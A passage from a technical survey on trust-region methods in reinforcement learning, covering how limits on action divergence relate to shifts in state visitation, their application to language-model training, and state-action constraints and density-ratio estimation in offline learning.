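A small change in action probabilities can greatly change state visitation, so the looseness is not purely a defect of the proof. In the two-state example, a TRPO limit of $\delta=0.01$ would allow the probability of leaving $S$ to rise from 0.001 to 0.0086 in a single update, which would raise the share of discounted time in $B$ from 9% to 46%. An engineer monitoring only the action divergence would miss this shift.

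Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO; Schulman and colleagues, 2017) is simpler to compute than TRPO because it replaces the explicit constraint with a clipped surrogate. For a sampled action, pushing the ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$ beyond a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 brings no further gain in the objective. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Raising an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100 and triggers clipping, but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability. Lowering another action's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is not clipped, but moves about 19 times as much probability.

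KL has the opposite weakness. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on average KL still allows rare, very large changes in the ratio, which can destabilise training. Both criticisms concern how to measure the action gap. A better measure would not remove the factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ that comes from converting a gap in actions into a gap in states.

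### Limiting visitation directly

Five years before TRPO, Peters, Mülling and Altun had already avoided the conversion. Their method, Relative Entropy Policy Search (REPS, 2010), treats the visitation distribution itself as the unknown. It maximises expected reward subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the observed state-action data, and requires the result to satisfy the flow equation. In the discounted notation used here, the problem is

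$$\max_\mu \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_\beta)\le\delta \ \text{ and the flow equation.}$$

Its solution reweights the data:

$$\mu(s,a) \propto \mu_\beta(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]-V(s)}{\eta}\right).$$

Here $V$ and $\eta$ are Lagrange multipliers. $V$ enforces the flow equation and acts as a value function, so the numerator resembles an advantage. A tighter limit $\delta$ means a larger $\eta$ and weights closer to 1. Working with visitation directly adds computation, because the algorithm has to solve for both multipliers at every update.

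By the chain rule, the state-action KL limit covers the state term as well as the action term. Pinsker's inequality then gives $\mathrm{TV}(d_\pi,d_\beta)\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$ with no horizon factor. For $\delta=0.01$ this bound is 0.07, whereas the same limit on the average action KL gives a bound of 7.0 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. In the two-state example, a state-action limit of 0.01 would hold the share of time in $B$ to 13%, while the action limit allows 46%. The two limits are not equally strict, so a much smaller action limit could give the same protection, but setting it would require knowing how much smaller, which depends on the dynamics.

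PPO-DICE (Touati et al.) applies a visitation penalty to neural-network policies. It maximises PPO's clipped surrogate minus $\lambda$ times a divergence between the new and old policies' state-action visitations. The error bound involves only the state distance, but the state-action divergence is easier to estimate and at least as large, so penalising it also controls the state distance.

A change of variables allows the estimate to be computed using only samples from the old policy. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two visitations apart, while the policy learns to raise the surrogate without making them easy to distinguish. The discriminator needed five training steps for every policy step. With fewer, it lagged behind the policy, and with more, it overfitted the current batch.

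Theory suggests total variation as the divergence, but it is hard to optimise with neural networks. KL performed better than chi-squared in every environment where Touati and colleagues compared them. This result concerns training stability and may not carry over to other uses, such as protection against reward errors. Performance also depended on the penalty strength $\lambda$, and on the Hopper robot only values between about 0.01 and 1 worked well. The error bound implies that $\lambda$ should match the largest advantage, so Touati and colleagues set it automatically to the 90th percentile of the advantages in each batch, which worked across environments.

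In another experiment without PPO's action clipping, the policy learned faster at first and then collapsed, so the visitation penalty did not fully replace a limit on actions. One likely reason is that the penalty depends on a learned estimate, which lags when the policy changes abruptly. Clipping does not have this lag because it uses exact action probabilities.

On 19 randomly selected Atari games, with 10 training runs per game, PPO-DICE had a higher average final score than PPO on 13, but on seven of those the two methods' intervals of one standard error overlap. The clearer gains include Asterix (6,200 against PPO's 4,300) and Atlantis (3.4 million against 2.1 million). PPO-DICE scored lower on the other six games, most clearly on BattleZone (19,000 against 29,000). It also improved on PPO and TRPO in most of the simulated robot tasks. These results suggest that adding a visitation penalty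 to PPO helps on many tasks, but not all.

### When nothing is discounted

Trust-region methods have since become standard for training language models, where the horizon problem is more severe. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model is treated as a policy, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only when the response is complete, so training does not discount later tokens. This means $\gamma=1$, which makes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ infinite.

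*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest step supported by TRPO's classical guarantee has radius $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$. This radius is about 0.0013 at $\gamma=0.99$ and zero at $\gamma=1$, where the trust region contains only the old policy. The theorem concerns only this radius and does not rule out useful trust regions without discounting. Practical methods choose a positive limit by tuning, which keeps the form of TRPO's constraint but loses its proof of improvement.

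When responses have at most $T$ tokens, the guarantee can use $T$ in place of the effective horizon. Qi and colleagues derive a penalty of $2R_{\max}T(T-1)D^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' token probabilities in any state. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the worst-case action distance with an average, and its penalty grows with the maximum length times the expected length.

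These bounds are very loose for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that for a response of 4,096 tokens with a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677, even though the largest possible reward is 1.

The improvement uses the fact that, in text generation, the state contains every earlier token. The KL between the two policies' state distributions at position $t$ is therefore exactly the sum of the average KLs at the earlier positions. The classical proof adds up total variation distances, so its bound on the gap between the state distributions grows in proportion to $t$. Adding up KLs and applying Pinsker's inequality once gives a bound that grows only as $\sqrt{t}$. Over the whole response, the error bound grows as $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$, and falls from 1,677 to 35.

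Another bound uses the KL over the whole response and grows only in proportion to $T$. With a total KL of 0.01, this bound is 8.2, or 4.1 if the algorithm also measures total variation directly. Even 4.1 is several times the maximum reward, although Li, Liu and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous. The bound of 8.2 would fall to 0.8 if the maximum per-token KL and the total KL were both ten times smaller, so the guarantee is informative only when the policies differ extremely little.

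Such differences can arise before any learning, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so identical parameters can produce slightly different probabilities. An average KL can be small despite a serious mismatch. In a simple example from the same paper, the KL is 1 in a single state that occurs with probability $p$ and zero elsewhere, so the average is only $p$. The paper's algorithm therefore discards a whole response if any token in it exceeds the KL limit, because an early mismatch affects everything after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the limit should be strictest at the start of a response, where a deviation affects the most later tokens, and should apply to accumulated drift instead of to each token separately.

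Visitation also shifts when several models work together. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that take turns writing in a shared conversation and are trained one at a time. If a developer saves computation by collecting conversations once and reusing them for every update, later updates rely on increasingly outdated states, because each update changes the conversations that the other models will see.

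With $n$ models and equal KL limits, the penalty in their bound is proportional to $1+2+\dots+n$ if the team reuses old conversations, and to $n$ if it collects new ones after each update. For four models, these values are 10 and 4. Their method, which collects new conversations after each update, outperformed single-model and sequential baselines by 7.1% on average.

### A fixed dataset as the anchor

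Offline learning is the extreme case of this staleness, because the agent never collects new data. The error bound still holds, with $\beta$ as the policy that collected the dataset. But because the trust region stays fixed around the dataset instead of moving with the policy, it limits how far the policy can move in total, not just the size of each update.

In the two-state example with a limit of 0.1 on the state distance, eight updates are enough to raise the probability of leaving $S$ from 0.001 to 0.05 if the anchor moves after every update. With a fixed anchor, the probability can never exceed 0.0024. This cap permanently limits the harm if leaving $S$ is a mistake, but it rules out most of the possible improvement if $B$ is the better state. A moving anchor would let the agent discover that improvement gradually. An online algorithm can therefore use a small limit and still change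 the policy substantially over many updates. An offline algorithm has to choose one limit that is loose enough to allow worthwhile improvement and tight enough to keep its estimates reliable.

The estimates also become harder offline. An online algorithm estimates the advantages of its current policy from new experience before each update. An offline algorithm can estimate the advantages of $\beta$ from recorded returns, but after one update it needs those of the new policy, which brings back extrapolation error. The action ratio can also be harder to compute, because an online algorithm knows the probabilities with which it chose its actions, while a dataset from doctors or human drivers contains only the actions they took.

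Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, analyse a fixed dataset for agents that operate phones and websites from screenshots. The agents train on recorded demonstrations and earn a reward for choosing the demonstrated action. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes an invalid action in a typical recorded state, $H$ the maximum number of steps, and $C$ the largest density ratio between the states the policy reaches at any step and those in the data. If a task can fail only through at least one invalid action, then

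$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - H\,C\,p.$$

For a 20-step task with $p=0.01$, the guaranteed success rate is 80% if $C=1$ and zero if $C=5$. The same accuracy on the dataset can therefore give very different guarantees when the policy is used.

They also show that limiting the KL between the policy and a reference model trained to imitate the demonstrations keeps $C$ bounded. If the KL between their action distributions is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, then $C$ exceeds its value for the reference model by at most $H\sqrt{2\epsilon}/q_{\min}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest state in the data.

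This bound is very weak because it depends on the probability of the rarest state, $q_{\min}$. In a dataset of 40,000 distinct and equally common states, $q_{\min}$ is 1/40,000, and with $H=20$ and $\epsilon=0.001$ the bound allows $C$ to increase by about 36,000. The result supports the direction of the effect but cannot explain its size in practice.

In the experiments, training with and without a KL penalty produced similar rewards on the recorded data, but performance on separate evaluations deteriorated without the penalty. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between accuracy on recorded steps and success in live tasks was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. For a model with 3 billion parameters, success on the AndroidWorld phone tasks rose from 21.7% without a penalty to 25.2% with a coefficient of 0.001, then fell to 20.0% with a coefficient of 0.05. A mild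 action constraint helped even though in theory it gave negligible control over visitation, and a strong one removed the benefit.

The trust-region argument also assumes the same dynamics for both policies, which is reasonable when the agent has just collected the latest batch in the environment where it will act next. If the data comes from an environment with different dynamics, the recorded advantages can be wrong for the target environment, and zero action divergence no longer guarantees zero state distance.

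## State-action visitation constraints

A learner with a fixed dataset can stay close to the data's whole pattern of states and actions, instead of matching only the choice of action in each state. It then solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D_f(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_\beta),$$

where $D_f$ is an f-divergence such as KL or chi-squared. *COptiDICE* (2022), a method for offline learning under safety limits, uses this penalty and describes $\alpha$ as the degree of pessimism. REPS sets a maximum for the divergence, whereas this objective sets a price for it.

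A KL penalty amounts to lowering the reward of each state-action pair by $\alpha\log w(s,a)$, where $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_\beta$ is the density ratio. If the policy visits a pair 100 times as often as it appears in the data, the reward for each visit falls by $4.6\alpha$.

### What the penalty controls

Suppose the learner judges a policy by a Q-function that it has fitted to the data. Let $e(s,a)$ be the amount by which this Q-function violates the Bellman equation for $\pi$ at a given pair. Adding up these violations along a run, as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, shows that the error in the predicted return is exactly $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]$. Training only makes $e$ small on average over the data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two averages:

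$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\beta}[e^2]}\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_\beta)}.$$

A small chi-squared divergence therefore means that a good fit on the data gives a good prediction for the policy. In the two-state example, the state-action divergence was 6.79, so the average error under the new policy could be up to 2.8 times the root-mean-square error on the data. Using the action divergence of 0.40 instead would give a factor of 1.2, which would be wrong because the formula requires the state-action divergence.

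Most offline algorithms nevertheless constrain only actions. A typical objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

BRAC uses a divergence such as KL for $D$. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to keep the policy's action near the recorded one. BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced along with their account of extrapolation error, trains a generative model of the recorded actions and selects from actions that are likely under this model. BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, compares samples of the two policies' actions using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. All four methods only require the action to be typical for the given state.

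### Common actions in rare states

An action can be common in a state that almost never appears in the data. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) identified a flaw in BCQ and BEAR, which both rely on the Q-value of such an action even if it is based on one or two samples.

For example, suppose an agent passes five junctions. At each one, the behaviour policy turns right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. Five right turns always give a reward of 2. Five left turns lead to a room with two buttons, which the behaviour policy presses equally often. Each button gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 1. All other routes give no reward, and there is no discounting.

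In a dataset of 10,000 runs, the behaviour policy reaches the room only about 3 times (0.032% of runs). If one of the few presses there pays 10, the estimated value of that button will usually exceed 2, and the learner will choose to turn left five times. This happens in about 26% of such datasets. A rule that excludes actions with a probability below 0.1 doesn't help, because every action on the route has a probability of at least 0.2.

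More data can make this problem worse before making it better. With 1,000 runs, the room rarely appears in the data and the learner goes wrong only about 3% of the time. With a million runs, it has hundreds of samples from the room and almost never goes wrong. Liu and colleagues also found, in a small test environment, that the success rates of existing algorithms fell as rare events began to appear in the data, then recovered when the dataset became very large.

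The flaw would disappear with unlimited data, because a policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes can reach only states the behaviour policy sometimes reaches. But the action probabilities multiply over successive steps, so a policy that always turns left reaches the room 3,125 times as often as the behaviour policy does.

Liu and colleagues fixed this by applying the threshold to the joint probability of state and action. Their algorithm estimates the data's state-action distribution $\hat\mu$, chooses a threshold $b$, and trains Q-values towards

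$$y = r + \gamma\max_{a'} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat\mu(s',a')\ge b\big]\,Q(s',a').$$

The method gives any pair below the threshold a value of zero. Since it assumes that no true value is negative, zero is the most pessimistic estimate. If rewards could be negative, a user would have to shift them up first, or the filter could make unfamiliar pairs look attractive. In the junction example, requiring about ten recorded visits per pair would give both buttons a value of zero, and the learner would turn right.

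The filter differs from an earlier method called SPIBB, which also identifies rare state-action pairs but falls back on the behaviour policy there. This works if the behaviour policy is known, but when the learner has to estimate it, as with doctors' treatment decisions, the estimate is least reliable in those rare states.

Liu and colleagues' algorithms found the optimal policy in two small environments designed to expose the flaw. Liu and colleagues also tested the filter on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with 10,000 recorded steps and varying amounts of random action in the data. The filter was the only method that outperformed both imitation and unconstrained Q-learning at every noise level. However, the reported scores for both the filter and the competing methods use the best of several thresholds for each dataset. A user who cannot test policies would have no direct way to find that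 threshold. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the highest one that still keeps a large part of the data.

Their experiment on the Hopper robot isolates the effect of constraining states more clearly. BCQ already screens actions, so they added only a check on states, which blocked value estimates from the 2% of recorded states that a generative model rated least typical. BCQ alone outperformed imitation at first, then collapsed as training continued. With the state check, it kept its gains. The result covers only one robot and five training runs, but the two algorithms were otherwise nearly identical.

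They also prove a guarantee relative to any policy $\tilde\pi$ that spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its discounted time at pairs below the threshold. If the function classes are rich enough and the density estimate is exact, then, leaving out an optimisation error that vanishes with enough iterations,

$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \le O\!\left(\frac{U}{b}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}\right)+\frac{V_{\max}\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

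Here $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value, $n$ the number of samples and $N$ the number of candidate Q-functions times the number of candidate policies. $U$ is the highest probability that any policy can give a single state-action pair at any step. The bound holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$. A lower threshold $b$ allows comparison with more policies but increases the sampling error. At $\gamma=0.99$, the last term equals $V_{\max}$ when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, so the guarantee is uninformative for policies that spend 1% or more of their discounted time outside the well-recorded region.

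### How much the data must cover

Older guarantees for offline learning assumed that the data covered every possible policy. Newer ones need only cover a single good policy, usually an optimal one, $\pi^*$. Single-policy coverage means that

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu_\beta(s,a)}$$

is finite, and preferably small. The smallest possible value is 1, when the data come from the optimal policy itself. All-policy coverage requires the same bound for every policy, including terrible ones.

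In the two-state example, suppose the agent has only one action in $B$ and staying in $S$ is optimal. With data from the base policy, which leaves $S$ with probability 0.001 per step, $C^*$ is 1.1. Covering every policy would require a bound of 11, because some policy leaves $S$ immediately. If the base policy never left $S$, $C^*$ would be 1 and the all-policy bound would be infinite, even though the data would come from the optimal policy. Similarly, Liu and colleagues note that doctors rarely choose treatments with a poor prognosis, so medical records may cover good policies well but bad ones hardly at all.

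Covering one policy is enough if the learner is pessimistic. Suppose its estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ never exceeds the true return, and is at most $\epsilon$ too low for the optimal policy. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest estimate, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\hat\pi)\ge\hat J(\pi^*)\ge J(\pi^*)-\epsilon.$$

This result holds even if the estimates for all other policies are far too low. Without pessimism, the learner could choose a badly covered policy whose estimate is inflated, so it would need accurate estimates for all policies.

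Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, turned single-policy coverage into a bound on the amount of data needed. The main step is simple. A dataset of $n$ samples contains about $n\mu_\beta(s,a)$ examples of a pair, so the sampling error there is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\mu_\beta(s,a)}$. For a deterministic optimal policy in an environment with $|S|$ states, averaging over its visits gives

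$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\sqrt{n\,\mu_\beta(s,a)}} \le \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)} \le \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|}{n}}.$$

State-action pairs with few samples do little harm if the optimal policy seldom visits them. For tasks with $H$ steps, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the resulting number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal return as $O(|S|H^2C^*/\epsilon^2)$.

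The survey adds that if $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy, but this is true only in the worst case. A dataset may lack the optimal policy's actions but still cover a policy that is much better than the behaviour policy, and Liu and colleagues' guarantee would then apply to that policy.

Real tasks have far too many states to count, so newer theorems replace $|S|$ with the size of the function classes that the learner searches. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, prove that their algorithm comes close to any comparison policy whose density ratio never exceeds $C$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and returns rescaled to the same range, the shortfall is at most

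$$O\!\left(\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal W||\Pi||\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\mathcal W$, $\Pi$ and $\mathcal Q$ are the sets of density ratios, policies and Q-functions that the algorithm considers.

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the comparison policy, $\mathcal W$ contains its density ratio, and $\mathcal Q$ contains the true Q-function of every policy in $\Pi$. The learner must also know the bound $C$ in advance and run enough optimisation steps. The samples must be independent, and their next states must follow the same dynamics the policy will face. Ko and colleagues describe the condition on Q-functions as strong but standard for algorithms of this kind.

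Quadrupling the data halves the error, but ten times worse coverage requires a hundred times more data, compared with ten times more in Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound. The guarantee is also loose. With $C=2$, $\gamma=0.99$, a logarithmic term of 20 and a million samples, the bound is 0.89 times an unstated constant, while the largest possible return is 1.

The $1/\sqrt n$ rate was an advance. *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier analysis, which penalised divergence from the data, achieved a rate of only $1/n^{1/6}$, at which halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The paper's method removes the penalty and enforces the flow equation more directly. A divergence penalty is therefore only one way to exploit partial coverage.

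Coverage alone is not enough when the learner has to generalise across states. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a result in which the number of samples needed can grow as $(d/2)^H$ even though the data cover all $d$ features of a linear value function, which would usually be enough in supervised learning. For $d = 10$ features and $H = 20$ steps, that is about $10^{14}$ samples. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that learning can be impossible even if the data cover a good policy, the function class contains the optimal Q-function, and every Bellman update stays within the class. Under the same conditions, learning is possible if the function class is linear.

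### Density, support and nearness

Constraints on actions and on state-action pairs can both be more or less strict. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of constraint on actions. A density constraint keeps the policy's probabilities close to the behaviour policy's. A support constraint allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold. A sample constraint allows only recorded actions in the training targets, and a neighbourhood constraint also allows actions within a small distance of these. By the same logic, the KL penalty on $\mu$ is a density constraint over state-action pairs, and Liu and colleagues' filter is a support constraint over them.

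Density matching preserves the behaviour policy's proportions, and therefore its faults. Suppose the best action in some state makes up 1% of the recorded choices there. Under a KL limit of 1, the learned policy can take that action at most 36% of the time, even if the data clearly show that it is best. If the action had made up half of the recorded choices, the policy could take it every time. A support constraint with a threshold of 0.5% would let the policy take the action every time in both cases.

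Extending a density constraint from actions to visitation can make this worse. Suppose 1% of the recorded runs take a good branch at the first step, the rest take a bad one, and the branches never meet. The KL divergence of the good policy's state-action visitation from the data's is $\log 100\approx4.6$. Its action term is only 0.046 at $\gamma=0.99$, since the policy departs from the usual behaviour only at the first step and then acts as the recorded runs on that branch did. A state-action penalty discourages visits to any region that is rare in the data, whether because the region is dangerous or because most of the people who produced the data were unskilled.

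Mao and colleagues prove that under a density constraint of size $\epsilon$, a policy's return can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is less than the largest possible return only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.000025. The bound is therefore too loose at practical settings to show that density constraints are too restrictive, and the evidence against them is mostly experimental.

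*Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li et al., 2023) introduces PRDC, which uses the same underlying algorithm as TD3+BC but replaces the imitation term, so the two can be compared fairly cleanly. For each recorded state, PRDC finds the recorded state-action pair nearest to that state and the policy's proposed action. It then pulls the policy towards that pair's action, which can come from a different but similar state. PRDC is still a constraint on actions, even though it compares state-action pairs, because it does not limit which states the policy will reach.

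Both methods were tested on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" data from its training history, and "medium-expert" data from both medium and expert policies.

| Dataset | Imitation | TD3+BC | PRDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 48.3 | 63.5 |
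| Hopper, medium | 52.9 | 59.3 | 100.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 18.1 | 60.9 | 100.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 75.3 | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 55.2 | 90.7 | 94.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 107.5 | 110.1 | 111.2 |

On the medium datasets, TD3+BC scores only 6 to 8 points above imitation, while PRDC gains far more on two of the three robots. The methods are much closer when the data include expert behaviour. This would be expected if density matching ties the policy to the average quality of the data.

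Ran and colleagues also built a corridor in which the agent must always go right. In one dataset, 99% of the recorded actions go left, and TD3+BC learned to go left everywhere. In another, half of the actions are $-1$ (left) and half are $+1$ (right). BEAR learned an action close to 0, their average, which appears nowhere in the data. BEAR was designed as a support constraint, but here its distance measure made the policy too conservative and led it to take out-of-distribution actions.

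PRDC solved even a version in which half of the states had no recorded moves to the right, by using those recorded in neighbouring states. The corridor suits PRDC because the same action is best everywhere. Near a cliff edge, the best action in a neighbouring state could be disastrous. A parameter sets how much differences in state count in the search for the nearest state-action pair. On Hopper, settings from 1 to 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 did poorly.

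Mao and colleagues compare more kinds of constraint. Their method, ANQ, uses neighbourhoods that are wide around poor recorded actions, where a better action may be nearby, and narrow around good ones. The average scores in the table are calculated from their totals for 15 robot locomotion datasets and 6 datasets in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze.

| Constraint on actions | Method | Locomotion | Maze |
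|---|---|---|---|
| Density | TD3+BC | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| Density | CQL | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| Sample | IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| Support | BEAR | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| Support | SPOT | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Neighbourhood | ANQ | 79.6 | 73.6 |

Density constraints do especially badly in the mazes, where the agent has to combine pieces of many mediocre runs. The methods differ little on expert HalfCheetah data, where all those in the table score between 92.7 and 96.7. BEAR and SPOT are both designed to enforce support but score 37 points apart on locomotion, so the kind of constraint doesn't determine the result. Support constraints require an accurate model of the behaviour policy, which is hard to learn when many different people or programs produced the data.

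Neighbourhoods avoid this model, but the theory behind them is weak for robots with many joints. Mao and colleagues show that neighbourhoods of recorded actions approximate the true support if the state has enough samples. With six-dimensional actions, as on HalfCheetah, halving the radius multiplies the required number of samples by at least 64, but datasets with continuous states usually contain only one action for any exact state. Small changes in action can also add up, and the bound on the resulting shift in state visitation includes the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, as it did for action constraints in general.

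Another weakness of density constraints is that they are usually equally strong in every state. *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar et al., 2022) gives the example of driving data, in which nearly everyone stops at a red light but people merge onto a highway in many different ways, some of them bad. A policy should imitate the data closely at the light but be selective about which actions it imitates when merging. The paper also tests a maze where the recorded actions were consistent in narrow corridors and almost random in wide rooms. CQL with a strong constraint copied the random behaviour and got stuck in the rooms, while CQL with a weak one hit the corridor walls. Reweighting the data to approximate a support constraint raised the success rate to 80%. A state-action penalty with a single $\alpha$ has the same limitation, because it penalises divergence equally in every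 state.

Recent methods enforce support through the design of the policy. They train a generative model that turns random inputs into realistic actions, then let the learner choose only the model's inputs. *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) found that this is not enough. In a simple navigation task, the policy concentrated on a false peak in the Q-function and got stuck at a wall, although its actions stayed within the support. Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied solved this, and the paper's method achieved the best overall results of those compared on 40 harder tasks. A constraint that only keeps actions plausible cannot remove a false peak within the support, because the peak is an error in the Q-function.

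The best benchmark scores above come from methods that do not directly limit which states the policy visits. According to *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), OptiDICE, the best-known method with a state-action visitation penalty, performs worse than value-based methods on large continuous tasks. Much of the difficulty is in estimating the density ratio and turning it into a policy.

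Ko and colleagues avoid the second of these steps. On eight simulated tasks with safety limits, their algorithm was the only one to respect the limit on every task. Its average cost was 0.30, where 1 is the maximum allowed, while versions of BCQ and BEAR adapted to safety limits averaged 3.11 and 3.80. But its average reward was also 0.30, whereas imitating the safe runs in the data had an average reward of 0.52 at an average cost of 0.82.

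### Unseen actions and changed dynamics

A KL or chi-squared limit on state-action visitation excludes every state-action pair missing from the data, including those with good actions. If a warehouse robot's operators always drove around a table clockwise, the learner cannot choose the shorter counterclockwise route, even if that route soon returns to recorded states. A total variation limit allows some unrecorded pairs, but without a way to generalise, the learner would have no basis for choosing among them.

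These constraints also do not detect a change in dynamics, because a state-action pair does not include the next state. Suppose that in the source environment the action "stay" always keeps the agent in $S$, and the behaviour policy always chose it. In the target environment, the same action moves the agent to the absorbing state $B$ with probability 0.05. A policy that copies the data exactly has zero state-action divergence on the recorded transitions, and the best possible coverage, $C^*=1$, if staying was optimal in the source environment. In the target environment, this policy spends 83% of its discounted time in $B$. The learner cannot detect this from the source data, however strong the penalty, and the coverage theorems no longer apply.

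## Estimating visitation divergences from samples

A state-action penalty depends on the density ratio $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_\beta$. A learner cannot compute this ratio from its policy alone because visitation also depends on the unknown dynamics. An offline learner also has no samples from $\mu_\pi$.

An older approach, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by the product of the ratios $\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$ over its steps. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* how quickly these products become unusable. If the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, the average squared weight of a run with $H$ steps is $(1+\chi^2)^H$. For $\chi^2=0.05$ and 100 steps, this is 131, so 10,000 recorded runs are about as informative as 76 runs of the new policy. Visitation ratios avoid the product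 because they compare how often the two policies reach a situation, rather than how likely each is to produce an entire run. In the two-state example, the average squared ratio over state-action pairs is 7.8.

### Training a classifier

If the learner has samples from both distributions, it can train a classifier to tell them apart. Let $p$ be the policy's visitation distribution and $q$ the data's, over states, pairs or transitions. Take equal numbers of samples from each, and let $c(z)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that $z$ came from the policy. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

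$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}[\log c(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\log(1-c(z))].$$

Each $z$ contributes $-p(z)\log c(z)-q(z)\log(1-c(z))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $c(z)$ to zero gives $p/c=q/(1-c)$, and therefore

$$c(z)=\frac{p(z)}{p(z)+q(z)},\qquad \log\frac{c(z)}{1-c(z)}=\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

The classifier's log-odds are the log density ratio, and their average over the policy's samples is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. In the two-state example, a perfect classifier of states would output 0.90 for $B$ and 0.16 for $S$. The corresponding log-odds are 2.22 and $-1.69$. Weighting them by 0.832 and 0.168 gives the state divergence of 1.57 found earlier.

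The samples from $p$ must come from the current policy, so after each substantial update the learner has to run the new policy and retrain the classifier. This is practical in a simulator or during online training, and ORPO, an algorithm for reducing reward hacking, works this way. An offline learner can run the new policy only in a learned model of the environment, whose errors then affect the estimated ratio.

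A second dataset can sometimes replace the policy's samples. In *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to separate expert recordings from an ordinary offline dataset. They then imitated the ordinary dataset, weighting each action by the classifier's odds that it came from the expert and dropping actions with low odds. This outperformed established offline methods on locomotion, maze and kitchen tasks. The experiment shows how much an accurate visitation ratio would help, but it does not show how to estimate one without expert recordings, which a learner would not normally have.

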